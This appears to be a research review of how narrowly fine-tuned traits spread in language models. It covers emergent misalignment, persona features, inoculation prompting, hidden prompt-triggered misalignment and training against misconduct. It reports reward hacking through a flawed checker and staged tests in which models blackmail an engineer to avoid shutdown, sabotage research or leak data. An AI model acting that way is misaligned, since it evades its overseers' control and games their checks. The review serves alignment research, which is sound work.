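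A small reconstruction suggests that the first route can work alone. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on replies that always included the word "Goblin", using one fixed system prompt for each model. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B also used the word under many other prompts, though nobody had reused its outputs as training data. When trained with some other prompts, the model used the word mostly under its training prompt.

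### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

Wang and colleagues studied what fine-tuning on insecure code and bad advice changes inside a model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations while it processed pretraining text. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most strongly.

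The strongest of these, named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one.

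One explanation is that flawed code in the training examples makes a malicious character more plausible. Strengthening that character lowers the loss on those examples, but it also changes answers on other subjects. The written reasoning of reasoning models provides some support for this explanation, since it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" after the models were rewarded for bad answers.

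The toxic persona feature doesn't explain all of the misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Later work with other models still supports the broader idea. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering with single features. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that preventing a model from using the relevant directions during fine-tuning kept broad misalignment at 0.024%, compared with 25.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.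 Blocking the directions only after fine-tuning, while a misaligned model was generating text, worked less well, so misalignment may also arise in other ways.

Both a broad change in behaviour and a narrow one would fit the training data. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine, or used old names only for birds, could have the same training loss as one that changed more broadly. In Bayesian terms, the examples are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the choice between them depends on their prior probabilities.

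A toy model shows how training can favour the broad solution. Suppose the tendency to give bad advice is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are features of the request, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that start at zero. Feature x₁ has a value of 3 in every request for advice. Feature x₂ has a value of 1 in medical requests and 0 in all others. Training on bad medical advice has to raise s to 6 on medical requests.

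| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | Size of change, √(w₁² + w₂²) | s on medical requests | s on other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Smallest possible change | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 6 | 5.4 |

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight here in proportion to the value of its feature. It therefore reaches the second solution, which carries over 90% of the bad advice to other subjects. Every training example is medical, so none penalises this.

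Real networks seem to behave similarly. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on bad medical advice in 2025, found that a narrow solution needed a larger change to the parameters than a general one to reach the same training performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who extended this work in 2026, found the general solution much easier to reach because it was more efficient and more stable. An efficient solution gets a low loss from a small change to the parameters, and a stable one keeps its low loss when the parameters shift slightly.

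Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the training steps. None of the runs combined an equally low training loss with clearly better behaviour elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find, because the schedules may all have led to similar solutions.

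Pretraining could explain why the broad features start out stronger. Betley, Cocola and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 must have processed many texts by 19th-century speakers, but none by someone who speaks like a 19th-century person only when asked about birds. The model therefore probably already represents the first kind of speaker but not the second. The researchers present this as speculation, and the measurements of parameter changes they cite come from work on medical advice, not on birds or politics.

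### How far the evidence reaches

A rival explanation is that any further training weakens the effects of a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues produced strong emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and fine-tuning on secure code caused none in the original experiment.

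The size of the effect also varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test items from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to size. In 2025, GPT-4o had been more susceptible than two smaller OpenAI models, which had suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable.

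The two extremes, Ministral and Qwen3.8, are both hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because it did not change much of that model's unusual architecture.

Training on insecure code, the original cause of emergent misalignment, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across these eight models on eight questions from the 2025 study. The same models became more discriminatory, with a Δ of 0.18, but those questions did not detect the change. Scores on a few striking questions can therefore miss a real change or exaggerate how often a model misbehaves in general.

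Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. Wang and colleagues had made their insecure-code model behave well again with about 120 examples of secure code, which suggested that misalignment was easy to reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) at first reported a similar result for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned when trained further on the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. This casts doubt on how easily the effects of such training can be reversed, although the study did reproduce the misalignment itself.

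Researchers mostly proposed explanations based on a model's character after seeing the results. Before publishing the insecure-code study, its researchers asked AI safety specialists to rate possible outcomes, and the specialists found the actual ones highly surprising. Graham and colleagues trained one model on snobbish answers about classical music and found that it moved politically right on some subjects and left on others, including the environment. They suggest that it had adopted the persona of a professor, whose politics are mixed. This is plausible, but if the model had moved right on every subject, they could just as easily have suggested the persona of a cultural conservative.

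Narrow fine-tuning may also be a poor stand-in for ordinary post-training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly trained models, including six with emergent misalignment. They ran each model on random web text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, traces of its training appeared in unrelated answers. A model trained on risky financial advice, for example, recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

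An AI agent that could inspect these differences identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no such trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the narrow models overfitted because every training example shared one theme, so a model could lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace.

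The goblin example shows that a trait can also spread during the training of a commercial model, but a preference for one word is a much smaller change than a new set of values. Wang and colleagues came closer to a realistic test by training a model to cheat on real programming tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment.

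Graham and colleagues added one ordinary assistant example to the training data for every economics answer. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original model on all ten political subjects, while the right-leaning model differed significantly on only two. Some of the effect therefore remains when the training data is more varied, but a set that is half economics is still far narrower than the millions of examples used to train a commercial assistant.

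## What determines how far a trained trait spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad advice can make it give bad advice on everything, or it can leave the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged. Until recently, researchers mostly learned which had happened by testing the trained model. In 2026, several groups tried to predict and control the spread. Some studied how a trait spreads between subjects, such as medicine and home repair. Others studied how it spreads between system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant" and an instruction to play a detective.

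### A straight line between subjects

In November 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues compared two persona rates for each model they trained: p_in, the rate on the subject of the training data, and p_out, the rate on another subject. Across many training runs, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is the probit transform, which turns a rate into a position on the curve's horizontal axis. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates can't fall or rise much further. The intercept α sets the outside rate when the inside rate is 50%, and the slope β determines how quickly the outside rate rises as the inside rate increases.

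With α = −0.5 and β = 0.7, an inside rate of 50% (probit 0) gives an outside probit of −0.5, which is an outside rate of 31%. An inside rate of 80% (probit 0.84) gives an outside probit of 0.7 × 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.09, which is an outside rate of 54%. The last column shows the effect of a lower slope.

| Rate inside | Probit | Predicted rate outside, β = 0.7 | Predicted rate outside, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
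| 20% | −0.84 | 14% | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 54% | 44% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 74% | 56% |

A simple mechanism would produce such a line. Suppose training raises a single internal tendency t, and a response shows the trait when t plus some random variation passes a threshold. If the variation is normally distributed, the rate on each subject is Φ(a + b·t), where a and b depend on the subject. The probit of each rate is then linear in t, so the probits for any two subjects fall on a straight line as t changes. The line is consistent with narrow training strengthening something the model uses for every subject, but other mechanisms could also produce it.

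Mukherjee and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. For unsafe advice, they trained the models on medicine or extreme sports and also tested them on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself repairs and social advice. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested finance, security and sports. When they pooled all five models, a single line fitted each pair of training and test subjects well. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9) in all ten unsafe-advice pairs and in the four sycophancy pairs with legal training.

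The line was less accurate for models that had not been used to fit it. When it was fitted on four models and tested on the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 unsafe-advice tests R² was negative, meaning the line did worse than guessing the tested model's average outside rate. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, but an error of that size lowers R² more when the rates vary little. OLMo was the clearest exception, with a slope of 0.16 from sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

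"Unsafe" had a broad meaning in these tests. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied the stricter scoring from the original insecure-code study to about 547,000 of the same responses, the share that counted as bad fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The relation stayed roughly linear, but most of the evidence concerns careless advice rather than open malice. Researchers also have to measure both subjects before they can fit a line, so the method can't predict the rate on an untested subject.

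### Moving along the line and changing its slope

Most training choices only moved a model along its line. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of a million. In the largest Qwen model, they also varied the length of training, the amount of data and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Across the weight decay settings, the slope for any pair of subjects changed by at most 0.13. A developer who trains more gently to limit a trait's spread therefore also gets less of the trait where it was wanted. This is like moving from the 80% row of the table to the 50% row.

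The choice of layers to train did change the slope. When the researchers trained only three consecutive layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for repairs was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. The last three layers gave a lower slope than the first three in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. Training only early layers could spread the trait more than training the whole model. OLMo's slope from medicine to sports was 1.15 with the first three layers, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with the last three.

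A lower slope does not guarantee less spread, because the intercept can also change. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared 302 pairs of runs whose inside rates differed by no more than two percentage points. In each pair, one run trained early layers and the other trained late layers. The late-layer run had the lower outside rate in 63% of pairs, and the median difference was only 2 points. Among pairs where both inside rates were at least 50%, the late-layer run had the lower outside rate in 94%, and the median difference was 28 points. Training late layers thus reduces spread mainly when the model has learned the trait well, as the last column of the table suggests.

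Nobody has explained the effect of depth. Steering results don't support the guess that the trait has its broadest influence in early layers. Steering towards unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The pattern may not be specific to personas, since it also appeared when the researchers trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages.

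For sycophancy, by contrast, the lines were almost the same for early and late layers and lay close to p_out = p_in, so the trait was about as common on new subjects as on the trained one. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The form of the questions may also contribute. In their examples, users give their name and state a mistaken belief, whether the subject is law or medicine. A model can learn to agree with any such belief, and a change of subject then hardly makes the request new. Dangerous advice about wiring is different because it depends on hazards specific to wiring.

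### Distance from the Assistant

Zhao and colleagues looked at system prompts instead of subjects. In their small reconstruction of OpenAI's goblin habit, the habit spread widely from some training prompts and barely at all from others. They proposed the persona hierarchy model in October 2026 to explain the difference. Under this account, the Assistant continues to influence a language model even when a prompt asks for another character. If the training prompt evokes something close to the Assistant, training changes this shared persona and the new behaviour appears everywhere. Training mostly changes the prompted character when that character is far from the Assistant.

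They tested this by measuring two quantities. Narrowness is the rate of the trained behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, leaving out prompts that ask for it. A behaviour that appears 60% of the time under its training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 points. For distance, they ran the model on 10,000 web texts after each prompt, averaged its activations at the last input token, and computed

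distance = 1 − cos(average with this prompt, average with no system prompt),

which they then averaged over a band of middle layers. They measured distance before any training, so it could serve as a prediction.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each combination of four behaviours and 15 training prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned versions. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 in Qwen3 4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. It varied between behaviours, and the researchers recommend using distance only to rank prompts, not to calculate how far a behaviour will spread.

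A separate experiment offers more intuitive support for the theory. The researchers trained Llama to give risky financial advice under an arbitrary system prompt, then asked it unrelated questions. When the prompt was a session number, narrowness was only 8 points, even though the number was a perfect cue for bad advice. When the prompt told the model to be a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, narrowness was 39 points. Evidently, a prompt needs more than being easy to recognise to keep the behaviour from spreading.

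Zhao and colleagues also looked for the trained behaviour inside the network. They replaced a trained model's activations with those of the untrained model on the same text, one layer at a time. When the behaviour was narrow, replacing activations at the system prompt's tokens removed more of it than replacing them at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. The reverse was true when the behaviour was broad. The tokens that open the assistant's turn occur in every conversation, which would explain how a change there could affect responses to every prompt.

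The researchers then tried to change narrowness deliberately. They first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under various system prompts. This reduced the narrowness of the sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points. They also trained the model to answer 8,000 web texts under a prompt describing a playful mentor exactly as it would with no system prompt. When they later trained reward hacking under the mentor prompt, the narrowness of the reward hacking was −0.1 points instead of 18.5. Training the model to answer as other characters had a smaller effect. These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation, but the second one also teaches the model to disregard the mentor prompt, so almost any theory would predict that later training under that prompt would spread.

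### Holding the Assistant in place

If broad spread comes from changes to the Assistant, preventing those changes should limit it. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + w · KL(original model ‖ trained model), with no system prompt.

Persona-preserving regularisation penalises the trained model for answering differently from the original when it has no system prompt, using the KL divergence between the two. In one test, Qwen was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which normally spreads the habit widely. The penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56% to 61%.

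They also tried it in reinforcement learning, measuring the divergence in the opposite direction on the current model's own responses. They trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems with a flawed checker that let the model define its own test function and receive full marks for a wrong solution. The table gives accuracy under the training prompt and with no system prompt, and the range of hacking rates across four prompts, one of which forbade hacking.

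| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 43.3% | 42–55% |
| With a KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting (described below) | 39.1% | 40.0% | 23–45% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 45.1% | 0–0.2% |

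The usual KL penalty also stopped the hacking, but it prevented most of the useful learning. The accuracy differences are small given only three runs per method, but the difference in hacking is large.

This is an impressive result for a simple method, but it only partly supports the theory. The hacking disappeared even under the training prompt, where the hierarchy model would have allowed it to remain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the trick so rare that training seldom rewarded it. The goblin experiment is a better test of containment because its demonstrations supplied the behaviour directly.

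### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts so that they describe or request the unwanted behaviour, and keeps the training responses the same. Developers remove this added text when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

The persona selection model suggests why it might work. In the earlier example, a hidden security flaw raised the probability that the Assistant was malicious from 1% to 83%. Suppose the prompt asks for the flaw, so that an honest character would write it with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.001. The probability of malice is then 0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.4), or about 1.2%, which is barely higher than the original 1%.

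*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect without characters. It measures how much the added prompt s raises the original model's probability of a response y to a request x:

A = log p₀(y | x, s) − log p₀(y | x).

If a response has a probability of one in a million without the prompt and one in a hundred with it, the prompt raises its log probability by about 9.2, which is the value of A. Making the response nearly certain requires raising its log probability by another 4.6 with the prompt, compared with 13.8 without it. Training with the prompt therefore has less to change, so it is less likely to alter the model's behaviour in general.

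Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code, and the model still learned to write insecure code. A prompt describing a coding assistant that made subtle errors also reduced the misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

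Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prompts helped with reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the most striking case, they trained a small Qwen base model only on programs that cheated by fitting the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because the cheating examples still taught it Python and the format of the task.

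Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it afterwards. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases, but the pattern did not hold for the Qwen base model, which did not follow the prompts. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In preliminary tests, longer training weakened the protection, and two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked.

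### What inoculation leaves behind

Tan and colleagues noticed that some system prompts could still bring out the behaviour they had inoculated against. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this happens easily. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. Restoring the prompt raised it to nearly 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model say it was Hitler again, though the rates differed greatly between runs.

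The last finding is hard to explain in terms of evidence about a character, because an instruction not to adopt unexpected characters gives no reason to expect Hitler. The model seems to have associated the behaviour partly with the words in the prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented token that marked unsafe training text. Negating the prompt often still produced misaligned answers.

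Diluting bad data with good data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary conversation. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions, but reached 22% when the researchers used a system prompt to make the model answer as a Python string. A trait that appears narrow may therefore still affect answers on every subject when the context resembles its training data.

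How far a trait spreads also depends on how developers produce the training responses. When tested with the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself, and 21.6% after training on those written by a Qwen model. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers in DeepSeek-V3.1. These findings may help explain a more favourable result from Anthropic, whose researchers reported in 2025 that inoculation cut misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning on its production environments, where the model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before responding. But the researchers tested the model without the inoculation prompt, so they would have missed any misalignment that the prompt triggered.

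*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow such triggers. It adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. It pairs clean examples with neutral, unrelated and negated prompts, so the model has to learn which prompts should not trigger the trait.

Another approach is to teach the model a justification for a behavior before it learns the behavior. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) first confirmed that inoculation prompts prevented broad misalignment when Llama 3.3 70B learned to reward hack. They then replaced the prompts with synthetic document training, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debate. Yet after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with average scores of 0.37–0.55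 per run against 0.25–0.36. If only the model's beliefs about hacking mattered, the documents should have helped. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it.

### How the explanations fit together

On all these accounts, a trait spreads when training changes something that many contexts share. The accounts differ on what keeps the change local. In the persona hierarchy model, it stays local when the training prompt's character is far from the Assistant. In the case for inoculation, it stays local when the prompt explains the behaviour well. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" describes a character far from the Assistant and also explains the behaviour well, so its success doesn't favour either account.

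Other prompts distinguish the two ideas better. A homunculus has no obvious reason to give risky financial advice, but the homunculus prompt still limited the spread of that advice much more than a session number did. This favours distance. There is also evidence for explanation, since Tan and colleagues' two descriptions of a coding assistant probably evoke similar characters, but only the one that mentioned errors worked. Both factors may contribute. Researchers could test this by training under prompts that are equally far from the Assistant but differ in how strongly they bring out the behaviour.

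The straight line describes how a trait spreads between subjects, and nobody has established whether it also holds between prompts. Inoculation should move a model off the line, because it reduces the spread of a trait while leaving much of the narrow behaviour in place. Training only the late layers also moves a model off the line, but lowering the learning rate does not.

The evidence for the line and the hierarchy comes from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, trained briefly on narrow data. OLMo's unusual slope shows that the numbers can differ even between models of similar size, so a developer of a much larger model would have to measure them again. Results from larger models support inoculation, but not consistently. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. Inoculation also did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' table, but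 they counted the hacking itself, whereas Jose and Stastny measured misbehaviour outside the programming tasks.

Commercial models also go through many stages of training, which most of these experiments leave out. Zhao and colleagues' two-stage results suggest that earlier training can affect how far a trait spreads. When they trained Qwen to mention goblins only under prompts for other characters, the habit appeared in 0.4% of answers under different prompts. When they first trained the habit with no system prompt, it appeared in 46% of such answers after the first stage and 68% after the second.

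## Training a character to hold in new situations

Developers can't write a training example for every situation in which people will use a model, so they want good behaviour to spread to settings nobody planned for, as widely as bad advice and mentions of goblins have. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described methods that partly achieve this, and other researchers tested how well the results last.

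### Refusing for a reason

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested AI models in staged scenarios that gave them an incentive to misbehave. In one, a model working for a fictional organisation has information that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave like this. Before this training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

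They first had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not give in, and fine-tuned the model on them. Misconduct fell only to 15%, despite the similarity between the training scenarios and the tests.

Next, the researchers generated new replies with a system prompt that described an assistant opposed to deception and open about its doubts, and they removed this prompt before training. The assistant still refused, but it now explained its ethical obligations instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. These explanations appeared in the visible reply because the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning. Training on the best set of these replies cut misconduct to about 3%.

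| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row comes from quite different conversations, in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asks the assistant what to do. The assistant itself faces no temptation and uses no tools. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19%, so advice about dilemmas helped little unless it was of high quality.

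Training on test-like scenarios did not improve results on an automated audit that covers many other kinds of misconduct. In each scenario, the assistant has a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to reach it. A model can do well by learning to decline in such scenes, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Adding ethical reasoning to the replies evidently did not solve this problem. Such training also makes the test less useful, because a low score no longer indicates good behaviour in general.

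The model trained on advice scored best on overall misconduct in the audit. Anthropic's commercial models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so the experiment with advice is better evidence.

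### Where training leaves gaps

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail: safety training accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities produced it as a side effect, or safety training didn't cover such situations. They favour the third. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests had the model act through tools.

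They suggest that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training gives no guidance. It treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI, and such stories often end badly in science fiction. In terms of the persona selection model, the situation elicits a different character from the one that safety training shaped.

Some of their results support this. In a sabotage scenario, the model misbehaved much more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Reinforcement learning for harmlessness lowered misconduct even in a model not trained on the stories, so that part of post-training was probably not the cause. The experiment left out training for other abilities, so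 it is weaker evidence about the effects of that training. The story results show that expectations about AI can affect behaviour, but they don't show that science fiction caused the original blackmail.

If gaps are the problem, broader coverage should help, even when it is superficial. The researchers took existing chats in which users made harmful requests, varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools that were useless for those requests. They left the users' messages unchanged. Misconduct in the staged temptations still fell somewhat faster during training.

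A more ambitious approach teaches the whole character through synthetic document training. Anthropic trained models on articles about Claude's constitution and on stories that described an AI's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. However, the model's answers about Claude's beliefs still differed from its answers about its own, so it had not fully adopted the character.

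OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a less encouraging result two months earlier. The company trained one copy of a model similar in size to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of scenarios in which AIs chose the right action, and a second copy on scenarios in which AIs chose the wrong one. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions resembling the scenarios. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, however, they scored about the same on most realistic chat tests, and neither did better than a model trained on neither set of scenarios on tests with agents.

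These results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's documents described a particular assistant in detail, and Anthropic followed them with safety training. OpenAI's stories were about AIs in general, and the company left out safety training to isolate the stories' effect. Documents may work best when later training examples connect the character they describe to the assistant's own replies.

### One set of cheeses, two values

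Developers can usually demonstrate good behaviour but not the motive behind it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Model Spec Midtraining* with an experiment about cheese. A model spec, like Anthropic's constitution, describes how a model should behave. Their method trains a base model on varied synthetic documents about its spec, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations.

The demonstrations in this experiment express preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A person might have these preferences because they value affordable things, favour American things, or like those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model from 2024, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations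 about cheese.

The copies generalised differently. The copy with the affordability spec preferred cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion, and the copy with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these subjects appeared in the cheese conversations.

Bayes' rule shows why this could happen. Let A be the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability and B that it favours America. After training on data D,

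P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the data leave the ratio at P(A)/P(B). The documents set P(A)/P(B) because they come first.

The documents might also have taught the value by themselves, with the cheese adding nothing. To separate the two effects, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

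T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is the strength of the value. If documents alone raise T by 0.2 and cheese alone by 0.1, simple addition predicts a rise of 0.3 from both. The formula measures any rise beyond that. It was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginally so in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama it was 0.16 for the American value but slightly negative for affordability. Each case had only one training run, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the materials, but the cheese experiment seems less dependable than the original result suggested.

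The same paper tested what happens when a few demonstrations contradict the documents. In its fictional world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Documents taught GLM-4.5-Air to follow a charter that shares work fairly and never mentions cost. The model then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter also made the cheapest bid. When the charter and the cheapest bid later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew against the charter reduced this to 13%.

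Bayes' rule makes that less surprising. Suppose the documents make the charter 99 times as plausible as profit-seeking, and each contradictory assignment is nine times as probable under profit-seeking. After three such assignments, profit-seeking is about seven times as plausible as the charter. Profit-seeking also fits all of the data, whereas the charter fits only 98%. The model arguably drew the right conclusion from its demonstrations, but this is a problem for developers, whose training data will always contain some mistakes. But the formula is too simple to predict the size of the change. In the reverse experiment, a model taught to seek profit still did so 46% of the time after the same proportion of contradictory examples, down from 92%.

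In conversation, the model that had switched to pursuing profit still showed knowledge of the charter and stated about as often as before that it preferred following rules, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues also applied their method to tests that tempt a model to misbehave, like those in Anthropic's study. Their spec discussed how fear of replacement can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single replies in ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model managed a company's email, learned that it might lose its position, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

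| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5 32B | Misconduct, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents alone did much less than combining them with demonstrations. But when Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, was trained on documents first, it needed only about one-fortieth as many demonstrations for a similar result. With Qwen3, this advantage disappeared at the largest scale, where demonstrations with written reasoning brought misconduct close to zero without any documents.

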